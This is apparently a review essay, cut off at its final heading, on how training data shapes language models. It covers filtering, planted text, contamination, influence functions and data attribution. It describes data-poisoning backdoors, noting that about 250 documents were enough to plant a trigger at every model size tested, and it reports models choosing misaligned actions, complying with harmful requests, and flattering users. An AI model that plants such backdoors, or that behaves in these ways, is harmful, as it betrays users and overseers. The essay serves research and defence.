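Random choice would produce the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is hardly a settled preference. The 9% is also less impressive than it looks, because the model was trained on about 2,800 documents on situations resembling each covered question, many of them probably close to semantic duplicates of the test. The 6% on held-back questions is better evidence that the model learned something general, although the same language model wrote both sets of questions.

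The evidence that stories about bad AI do harm is weaker. Adding more of them did not change results on the held-out questions. Removing text about AI did help, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the improvement can't be attributed to the absence of bad examples alone.

Some of the effect lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained with added good examples. Oddly, the model trained with extra bad examples ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. Adding good examples lowered the average score on seven ability tests by two to four points. Each training run took about 20,000 processor-hours, too many for Tice and colleagues to repeat any and measure how much the results vary by chance.

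### When good and bad uses share the same knowledge

A filter sorts text by subject, but the same virology can serve a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme. Many terms on O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list are common in immunology and laboratory work. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue that filtering a dual-use field destroys legitimate expertise, and that a developer must retrain whenever the definition of hazardous changes. They also argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has been trained on the material it is meant to refuse.

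Their alternative, Token Inoculation, marks hazardous sentences instead of deleting them. They continued pretraining finished models on 15,000 documents, a third of them papers on hazardous biology. About 40% of the sentences in those papers scored as hazardous, and they put a special token before each one. They then fine-tuned the models to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and refuse them when it was absent. A company that serves the model to the public never supplies the token, so the model refuses hazardous questions.

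The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A score below 25% on hazardous biology is possible because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. RMU is an unlearning method, meaning that it tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

| Method | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | General knowledge (parts of MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusal training only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
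| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Refusal training alone made the model refuse far too many harmless questions. Token Inoculation did much better than refusal training, but only slightly better than RMU in this table. The difference between Token Inoculation and RMU is clearer when the models write their own answers. Token Inoculation refused 88% of the hazardous questions, while RMU mostly answered them incorrectly. RMU's responses contained potentially usable detail twice as often (13.8% against 6.9%). But Token Inoculation also refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, while RMU refused none.

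Lee and colleagues tested whether knowledge makes refusals more precise by varying the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge confined their refusals more closely to hazardous questions, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs.

Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about. After refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because filtered models could tell medicine from everything else but were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. The argument for keeping the knowledge is stronger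 in fields where a model should answer some questions and refuse others, since the model then needs to make that finer distinction.

Keeping the subject in the corpus leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights. Lee and colleagues assume that the developer never releases the weights, and say that an open-weight model would need other defences as well. They didn't compare their method with a model pretrained on filtered text. Their experiment also doesn't show where the original models learned the biology, because it only added text to models that already knew it.

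*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to get both benefits by training a model to keep a subject in a separate part of its parameters, which the developer can then remove. The evidence so far comes from removing harmless subjects, such as Spanish, from models that have at most 254 million parameters and are too small for a meaningful WMDP score.

Developers who don't release their weights could also offer two versions of a model. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered one for the public and a full one for vetted users, and estimate that a developer could add the missing subject back without retraining from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt, so a company could give trusted researchers a filtered model and a library of the removed papers.

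Who chooses the subject to remove is a separate problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors can use alignment methods, notes that simple keyword filters can remove a historical event as easily as a hazardous technique, and that newer classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. If someone filters a public corpus this way, every model trained on it will have the same gap, and its developers may not know.

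## Planting text in the corpus a known number of times

Removing documents can show that a model needed them, but not how many it needed. To measure that, researchers plant chosen passages in a corpus a known number of times, train a model on it, and test what the model retains.

In natural text, a sentence that occurs 256 times may be an advertising slogan, and a model may reproduce it because it is simple rather than because it is repeated. Planting text avoids this problem if researchers choose at random which passages get 256 copies and which get none. The two groups are then equally simple on average, so a large difference in what the model reproduces must come from the copies.

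The best comparison uses a twin, a second model trained in the same way on the same corpus without the planted text. For passages planted k times,

effect(k) = average score of the planted model − average score of its twin,

with both models tested on the same passages. The twin's score shows how much a model can guess or work out from other text. Researchers with only one model can compare passages that got k copies with passages that got none, but they would miss any effect of the planted passages on the others.

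### How a model learns and forgets an invented fact

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) supplied the invented facts that later studies reused. GPT-4 wrote the passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The researchers resumed training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from saved checkpoints and inserted the passages during training. They inserted some passages ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart, others ten times in different wordings, and others only once.

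After each exposure, the model gave a higher probability to the correct ending of a sentence about the invented fact. The gain was largest for a sentence copied from the passage, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for a statement that combined several sentences. It then shrank as the model trained on other text. If R(t) is the share of the gain that remains t steps after its peak, then

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁),

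so the model loses about the same share each time t doubles. For exact sentences, a 7-billion-parameter model partway through training had a = 0.25 after identical copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. Identical copies produced a larger gain at first, but the model also forgot it faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups had reached a similar level.

The 7-billion-parameter model learned more from each exposure than the smaller one, but a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues infer a learnability threshold, meaning that if a fact appears so rarely that the model loses the whole gain before the next exposure, further training will never teach it. This would help explain why models know so few rare facts. However, they extrapolated the threshold from the forgetting curves, and they expect its true value to vary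 between kinds of facts.

### Hubble's twin models

Chang and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier state. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained twins from scratch. Their eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two corpus sizes (100 billion and 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text), and training with or without planted text. They planted five kinds of text:

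- short passages from popular and little-read books, and from Wikipedia articles newer than the corpus
- one of two paraphrases of the same sentence, chosen at random
- invented biographies, with details such as a birthplace and an email address, and the openings of real human-rights cases
- chats under randomly assigned usernames
- questions with their answers from several benchmarks, including MMLU

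The researchers randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, though the smaller collections used fewer of these levels. To make the counts exact, they searched the corpus with an infini-gram index, deleted 7,540 documents that overlapped with the longer texts, and discarded short texts that the corpus already contained. They also trained three models, each with only one group of planted texts (copyright, privacy or test questions). These models behaved like the one trained on all three groups, so the groups barely affected one another.

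The table shows how well the larger model's loss separates planted from unplanted texts after 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the chance that a random planted text has a lower loss than a random unplanted text of the same kind, so 0.5 means the copies made no difference.

| Copies | Little-read books | Invented biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
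| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Planting a text once had almost no effect, while planting it 64 times had an obvious one. A low loss on a text doesn't mean that the model can reproduce it word for word. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss, but word-for-word reproduction increased only with 16 or more copies.

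The risk from the biographies depended on what an attacker already knew. After 16 copies, an attacker who had the rest of a biography could get the same model to pick out the missing detail almost every time, while one who had only the name did much worse. At high numbers of copies, name-only attacks worked better on a model trained on paraphrased biographies than on one trained on identical copies. This supports the suspicion that varied wording, as well as repetition, helps models recall frequent facts.

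Models can also reveal things that the planted text only implies. The speakers in the chats had personas that were never stated in the training data. In the best case, after 64 copies, the model matched a persona to the right one of ten usernames 34% of the time.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues also tried to make the largest model forget half of the texts it had been trained on 256 times and keep the other half. All three unlearning methods they tested damaged the model's memory of both halves.

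### The same copies in a larger corpus

The planted texts total 79.9 million tokens in both corpora, so they are five times as diluted in the larger one.

| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Planted share of the corpus | 0.08% | 0.016% |
| Training steps | 48,000 | 238,500 |
| Planted texts per step | 17 | 3.4 |
| Average gap between copies of a text with 16 copies | 3,000 steps | 14,900 steps |
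| Average gap between copies of a text with 256 copies | 188 steps | 932 steps |

In the experiment, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus on nearly every task, so the number of copies alone is not enough to predict memorization. Wei, Godbole and colleagues conclude that frequency relative to corpus size determines the risk. If only relative frequency mattered, 64 copies in the larger corpus would have the same effect as 12.8 in the smaller one, but two corpus sizes are too few to show that the relationship is exactly proportional.

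Dilution also weakens the effect of leaked test questions. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted questions from seven benchmarks and compared accuracy on them with accuracy on held-out questions. An earlier study, known as Chinchilla, had recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter as the best use of computing power. In a model with 124 million parameters, planting 12 copies of each question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the model trained on twice the recommended number of tokens, but had no detectable effect at 15 times that number.

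A comparison between two studies also suggests that planted text has less effect when it is diluted by more training data. Bordt and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model at the Chinchilla ratio, on roughly 32 billion tokens, and four copies of the planted text raised accuracy by about 16 points. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 210 billion tokens, and four copies raised accuracy by about one point. The architectures and corpora also differed, so dilution may not explain the whole gap.

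Developers who enlarge a corpus usually enlarge the model too, which works against dilution. The larger Hubble model memorized more than the smaller one on every task when both were trained on the same corpus with the same number of copies of the planted text.

### Early and late copies

In six other Hubble models, each with a billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, the planted text appeared only during one half or one quarter of training. When it appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized it, though earlier checkpoints had. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread evenly throughout training.

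Bordt and colleagues saw similar forgetting in a larger model. Training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo checkpoint on four copies of test questions raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive text early in training. This helps only if the developer can identify the sensitive text and has a reason to keep it, since deleting it would be safer if there were no such reason. Early placement also protects only the final model, so a fully open developer who publishes early checkpoints would release versions that still retain the text.

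### Deliberate contamination

In Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, planting one copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on some benchmarks. The models mostly did no better on unplanted questions from the same benchmark, and they did worse on the unplanted questions in WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Planting paraphrases of MMLU questions also didn't help the models answer the originals.

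This seems to contradict Spiesberger and colleagues, who found that training on rewritten versions of some of a benchmark's questions raised scores on the rest. But they fine-tuned a finished model on a set made up largely or partly of such questions and worked solutions, whereas Hubble scattered the questions and short answers through pretraining. A few leaked questions in a web corpus are more like the Hubble case, while a mid-training set built around one type of problem is more like the fine-tuning experiments.

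Godey and colleagues deliberately contaminated their Gaperon models by adding benchmark test questions, some with the answer options shuffled, to the data for the last stage of training. The contaminated 8-billion-parameter model scored 65% on MMLU, compared with 52% for the uncontaminated one. For the 24-billion-parameter models, the scores were 80% and 52%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved on average.

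Training on the answers raised scores less than one might expect. Test questions had to make up 16% of the mix before the 8-billion-parameter model matched the overall score of Qwen2-7B, an open-weight model of similar size. When they made up more than 75%, the model memorized them so rigidly that a slight change in the prompt's format could ruin its score. Another language model, used as a judge, also rated the model's stories as less coherent and less original after contamination.

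Godey and colleagues suggest that the ordinary text in the mix kept the model from memorizing the questions completely. Differences in format may also have mattered. Bordt and colleagues' models got about 95% of questions right after 144 copies, but they were tested on exactly the text that had been planted.

Contamination also raised accuracy from 39% to 56% on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions that Godey and colleagues had left out of the training mix. Scores on three other omitted tests changed little. High scores on a new benchmark therefore don't prove that a model is uncontaminated, though the model may have learned some useful medicine or become better at multiple-choice questions.

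The same project also planted text to test the filters that developers use to select high-quality web pages. The researchers hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 web documents and ranked the full set with four filters. The filter used to build DCLM put every MMLU and school-mathematics question in the top 5%. A developer who kept only that top 5% would make leaked questions like these about 20 times as common in the training data.

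### Correcting an inflated score

Planted questions can also help correct a contaminated test score. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers "spike" their corpus with some of a benchmark's questions. Because the developer knows how often each planted question appears, they can use these questions to see how a model's responses to memorized questions differ from its responses to new ones.

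The correction uses two estimates for each question i. The first, cᵢ, is the probability that the question is contaminated. It is based on the tokens that the model finds least probable, since even those tend to become more probable when a model has memorized a text. The planted questions are used to convert this measurement into a probability. The second, qᵢ, is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without contamination. It is based on how confident a different model is in the right answer, adjusted using questions that were not planted. If yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score over n questions is

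(1/n) Σᵢ [cᵢ qᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) yᵢ].

A correct answer to a question with cᵢ = 0.8 and qᵢ = 0.4 counts for 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 of a point instead of a full point.

Researchers can check the method with the Hubble twins, because the twin without planted text gives the uncontaminated score. Wei, Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them contaminated. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points.

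| Contaminated questions | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works well when the leaked questions are a random sample and have many copies in the corpus. When only easy questions leaked, it makes the score less accurate, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway and the formula subtracts some of that credit. When only hard questions leaked, about half of the error remains. A developer therefore needs some idea of which questions leaked before trusting the corrected score.

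A simpler version uses only cᵢ and gives less weight to questions that are probably contaminated. Ten planted questions are enough to calibrate it, whereas estimating qᵢ takes several hundred questions. The planted text does not have to come from the same benchmark. With heavy random contamination, calibrating on planted Wikipedia passages left an error of 5.5 points on MMLU, compared with 4.7 when calibrating on planted MMLU questions.

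The simulations covered only exact copies, so they don't show whether the method can correct for paraphrased questions. Only the developer can plant the text, so outside evaluators would need the developer's cooperation.

### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular trigger. Godey and colleagues planted two harmless backdoors in every Gaperon model. Each trigger was a sequence of three Latin words. The planted texts switched from English to French after one sequence and to German after the other. Each model was trained once on each of the 25,600 texts per trigger, in a run of 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The smallest model switched languages in about 90% of tests with a trigger, and the two larger models did so in at least 98%.

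This shows that a backdoor can survive a long training run, but not how few texts would be enough to plant one. Godey and colleagues also trained the Gaperon models on 130 sets of invented facts from Chang and colleagues, but left the analysis of those to later studies.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number needed therefore changed by less than a factor of 2.5 across model sizes, while the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold.

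This seems to conflict with Hubble, where the same number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus. Model size may explain part of the difference. Hubble compared models of the same size, whereas Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged the model and the corpus together, at the Chinchilla ratio. Since larger models learn more from each exposure, the larger model could roughly offset the larger corpus. When Bordt and colleagues scaled both together, the effect of planted test questions didn't shrink either. Four copies added 6 points for their smallest model and about 16 for their two largest.

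But model size can't be the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the backdoor worked about equally well.

The studies also measured different outcomes, which probably explains much of the remaining difference. To recite a Hubble passage, a model must retain many arbitrary details, and training on other text gradually erodes them. A backdoor is a single rule that all the poisoned documents teach, and its trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so little of the later training contradicts it. The measure of success may also have hidden some dilution. Souly and colleagues counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output (how improbable the text is) by more than 50. In models trained with 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200, so the effect could weaken considerably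 and still count as a success.

Both studies found that models can forget planted text. When Souly and colleagues added a language-switching backdoor to a Pythia model and then continued training on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened. To test the remaining disagreement directly, researchers could plant both triggers and passages in the same models' training corpus and vary only its size.

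The answer matters to developers who filter hazardous text, because every filter misses some. If the missed pages act like Hubble's passages, a larger corpus makes them less harmful. If they act like poisoned documents, a few hundred could be enough to do harm in a corpus of any size. It isn't clear which comparison is closer, because neither experiment measured hazardous knowledge, which many pages may state in different words.

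### How planted text differs from real text

Most planted texts are exact copies, each in its own document, spread evenly through training. Real information about a person or a technique appears in many wordings, often alongside related pages. A model may therefore learn a real fact from fewer mentions than an invented fact about a government of Mars, which nothing else in the corpus supports. But developers usually remove duplicates, so 256 identical copies of a passage would be unusual in a modern corpus.

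Hubble provides one test of whether related text makes passages easier to memorize, because other web pages discuss popular books more than obscure ones. The 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference between the two groups, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorized passages from popular books only slightly better. But related text may help more with recalling facts than with reciting passages.

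The Hubble models are also small. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has almost 70 times as many parameters as the largest one and trained on 40 times as much text. Even so, the Hubble project took about 200,000 processor-hours. Hubble has only one main model for each combination of conditions, so it gives little information about how much results vary between training runs. Souly and colleagues trained three models for each of their main conditions.

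Running several experiments in one training run saves compute. Bordt and Pawelczyk combined ten, changing 1.8% of the data in total, and reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies. They tested for interactions between the experiments and found them negligible. In one of the ten, a program tested the model on some invented facts every 1,000 steps and used the results to adjust how often those facts appeared in the remaining data. By the end, 25% of the model's answers to questions about the facts were correct. The largest model they trained this way has 2.7 billion parameters.

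## Estimating which training documents shaped an answer

A web page that works out a 15% tip on a $40 restaurant bill may help a model calculate 20% tax on a £65 coat. The page and the answer share no distinctive phrase, so OLMoTrace, which looks for word-for-word matches, can't connect them. An influence function can in principle connect them, because it compares texts by how training on them would change the model's parameters.

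*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated the influence of 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text on the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. On simple mathematical problems, the models seemed to rely on documents that describe or apply a similar procedure, rather than retrieving a stored answer.

### The formula

The influence of one training document on one answer is

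influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document).

- g(document) is the gradient of the loss on the training document. It has one number for each parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased.
- g(answer) is the same list for the loss on the answer, −log p(answer | question). The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up, after H⁻¹ has adjusted one of them.
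- H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, of the average training loss. It has a row and a column for every parameter and records how the slope for one parameter changes as another one moves. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

Dividing the result by the number of training documents approximates Δ, the effect of removing a set of documents, for a set of one document. A positive value means the document made the answer more probable.

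A two-parameter example shows what H does. Suppose the answer's gradient is (1, 1), document A's is (4, 0) and document B's is (0, 1). Without H, A scores 4 and B scores 1. If the curvature is 8 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, with no interaction between them, A's score becomes 4/8 = 0.5 and B's becomes 1/0.5 = 2. A's score falls because moving the first parameter would quickly make the model worse on the rest of the corpus, so adding A hardly moves that parameter.

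The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Developers of large language models usually stop before that point, so the formula is an approximation even when it is computed exactly.

### Shrinking the calculation

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, replaced it with a series of cheaper corrections, in a method they call TrackStar:

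- They divide each entry of a gradient by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the training software has already recorded.
- They compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients.
- They reduce the weight of directions that many gradients share, especially those common to all questions of one type, such as the wording of a question template.
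- They scale every gradient to length 1, because long documents tend to have large gradients and would otherwise come first whatever their content.

The score is the dot product of the two resulting lists and lies between −1 and 1. It can be used to rank documents, but after the last step it no longer estimates how much the probability of the answer would change.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues applied TrackStar to all 365 million passages of C4, on which they had trained their own 8-billion-parameter model. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, or about 540 bytes per token, compared with seven bytes per token for infini-gram.

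### Word search against gradients

The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25 and embedding search on 5,415 factual questions. Another language model judged whether each retrieved passage states the fact. To measure a passage's effect, they trained the finished model on it for one step and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this increase over the top ten passages for each question.

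| Method | Average of 1/rank for the first passage stating the fact | Questions with such a passage in the top ten | Rise in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Embedding search | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Plain word search was much better than TrackStar, a gradient-based method, at finding passages that state a fact, but worse at finding passages that change the prediction. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

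This is partly because a passage can make an answer more likely without stating it. The model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, an American professor. The model may have guessed from the first name, in which case the passage supported the guess. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage stated only that he was born in Amsterdam.

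TrackStar also misses passages that do state the fact. Once a model confidently predicts that Munich is in Germany, the sentence stating this contributes little to a passage's gradient, so the rest of the passage determines its score. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why TrackStar found fewer relevant passages for the most frequent facts than for moderately frequent ones. Other results were noise. For example, the top passage for a query about the city where Cadillac was founded was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

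Each test favors one kind of method, though. Questions about named people and places suit word search, because a passage stating the answer usually contains the names. The single training step suits gradient methods, because the change it causes is, to a first approximation, a product of two gradients. Even with that advantage, TrackStar without the curvature correction and the scaling to length 1 raised the probability by only 0.04%.

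The disagreement shrank as models grew and trained for longer, and TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages that state the fact. Some disagreement remained at 8 billion parameters.

Tracing wrong answers was less informative. Of 1,592 answers marked wrong, 28.5% had a supporting passage among TrackStar's results, but many of these answers were correct alternatives, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. Most of the other passages matched only part of a name or neither name, which suggests that the model was guessing and had not been trained on a false statement.

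### Where Olmo 3's social reasoning comes from

Since then, researchers have tried to make the scores more reliable by averaging them over many documents. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used TrackStar to find which parts of Dolma 3 help the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reason about social situations. Classifiers sorted the web pages and PDFs by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 categories, such as forum questions about social life. The researchers sampled 10,000 documents from each category, or all of them in the 17 smallest, for a total of 5.68 million of the corpus's 1.26 billion distinct documents. The whole project took about 37,000 processor-hours.

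They scored the documents against four multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, the social science part of MMLU, the science and engineering part of MMLU, and SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. Technical documentation had the highest average score of any format on the first three, and customer support pages had the highest on SocialIQA. Texts about literature and social life had positive average scores on SocialIQA and negative ones on the other tests.

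Across all 576 categories, SocialIQA scores correlated with scores on the other tests at only 0.06 to 0.22, while the other tests correlated with one another at 0.53 to 0.86. (The paper also gives 0.76 as the lower end of that range, but 0.53 fits its other statistics.) So social science knowledge had more in common with natural science than with social reasoning.

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* says Olmo 3's social reasoning relies unusually heavily on narrative, interpersonal writing. The evidence is better for interpersonal writing than for narrative writing. Creative writing, the format that includes stories and novels, scored close to neutral. Much of the result for literature comes from one category, customer support pages about literature, which scored 16 standard deviations above the average category on SocialIQA. Matlin and colleagues describe these pages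 as short, dialogue-rich questions and answers from book clubs.

The published scores give a rough estimate of this category's effect. Literature's average score is 0.91 points higher on SocialIQA than on ARC-Challenge, the largest such gap of any topic, and the category accounts for about 0.75 of those points. Without it, the gap would be about 0.17 points, and SocialIQA's correlations with the other tests would rise to between 0.35 and 0.37. SocialIQA would still be the outlier, but a less extreme one.

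The sampling also limits what the scores mean. Dolma 3 contains only about 34,000 customer support pages about literature, compared with 44 million academic texts on science and technology, but the study sampled 10,000 documents from each category. As Matlin and colleagues note, the scores therefore measure how much an average document of each kind helps, not which kinds supplied most of the ability. A proportional sample of the same size would have left too few documents in most categories to measure.

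### The check by unlearning

To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues trained copies of Olmo 3 to unlearn selected documents. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the study's data page, one copy unlearned the 200 highest-scoring documents in a topic, and another unlearned 1,000 random documents from the same topic. Three runs for each of 24 topics gave 72 comparisons per test. The project's website lists how much more accuracy the models lost from unlearning the high-scoring documents than from unlearning the random ones.

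| Test | Median extra loss, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly passed the check on SocialIQA, even though the random sets were five times as large. On the two parts of MMLU, the effect was weak or absent. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones.

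Even the SocialIQA result supports only part of the study's conclusion. Each comparison stayed within one topic, so it doesn't test whether literature matters more than, say, software. Unlearning also uses gradients from the finished model, much as the scores do. Unlearning a document can therefore harm a related ability even if the model learned little from that document during pretraining.

The August 2026 revision of the paper adds two models trained on other open corpora: Comma and a DCLM model. The unlearning result held for both, but the categories that helped were different. A map made from Dolma 3 is therefore a poor guide to which text models trained on another corpus depend on.

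### From a behaviour to single preference examples

Post-training data is easier to study because it is small enough that researchers can change it and repeat the training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has used Ai2's data to trace unwanted behaviour to examples in the preference stage, where a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Its researchers compare the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) instead of gradients.

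Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, started from a fault in OLMo 2 7B. After preference training, the model complied with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It had refused these prompts before the training, and it still refused the requests without the instruction.

For 150 such requests, the researchers subtracted the activations for the old answer from those for the new one and averaged the differences. They then subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted answer in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction of the average. In the top pair, the accepted answer complied with a request for a crude comic trading card about a real American football player, and the rejected answer refused.

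They tested the ranking by repeating the preference training from the checkpoint just before it and measuring harmful answers to 120 prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

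Removing the pairs did not lower scores on mathematics or instruction following, though swapping them slightly lowered the mathematics score. An adapted gradient method and a language model judging toxicity both did worse than ranking by activations at 30,000 pairs, but better when the researchers removed the smallest number they tried. Ranking by activations cost about $30, not counting the cost of building the comparison vector, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge.

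This is much stronger evidence than unlearning provides, because it comes from models that never trained on the removed pairs. It applies to the 30,000 pairs as a group, about 8% of the data. No one retrained without the trading card alone, and removing one pair out of 378,000 would probably make no measurable difference.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict such changes before training. They used the 260,000 preference pairs in Dolci, Ai2's post-training data for Olmo 3, but ran their main tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. To find patterns in the pairs, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. If a feature is more common in accepted answers than in rejected ones, training should make it more common in the model's own answers.

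Across groups of features, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in what actually changed. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate on prompts unlike the training data.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the method found accepted answers in Dolci that complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, and that models trained on Dolci became more willing to do the same. The models also gave more links on sensitive subjects, nearly all of them invented, and flattered people who asked nonsensical questions about physics, though a general test for flattery had shown almost no change. One cluster of pairs taught the model to write fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills fish, a behavior evaluators would be unlikely to test for.

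Training on corrected data restored the refusals but only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery. To test their method on a problem with a known cause, the researchers added mentions of goblins to some of the training answers until the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses. The method identified the added mentions as the cause and largely removed the effect.

Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, told Ai2 in September 2026 that the reproducible training pipeline let the team change one component and compare the result with the official Olmo checkpoints. However, the method doesn't transfer directly to pretraining, because a web page has no rejected version to subtract.

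### Which checkpoint, and which test

An influence score describes a document's effect on one checkpoint. A sentence that taught the model a fact early on may have almost no gradient by the end of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, therefore treat influence as changing between stages of learning. TracIn, an older method, adds up gradient products over several checkpoints. Outsiders can do this with fully open models, but each checkpoint needs its own set of gradients, and each set would take up another 87 terabytes at TrackStar's scale.

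Matlin and colleagues took the documents' gradients from the base model and the answers' gradients from the instruction-following version, which handles test prompts more reliably. This assumes that post-training did not change the curvature in ways that matter. They then made the base model unlearn the documents, so a weak result could come from the mismatch between the two models or from poor scores.

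The best test of any ranking is to remove the top documents, pretrain again and see whether the answer changes. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues thought this would take too much compute and used a single training step instead, and Matlin and colleagues used unlearning. Neither method shows whether the model would have learned the same thing from the rest of the corpus. Researchers could now run the full test with the smallest Olmicro model, although a ranking that passes at 275 million parameters might still fail in a larger model.

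## Whether the findings hold for models with secret training data

Most experiments on open corpora have used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The companies with the most capable models keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on those models. Some findings probably still hold for them because they depend on how language models learn in general, but others depend on what a particular corpus contains and may not.

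### The gap in late 2026

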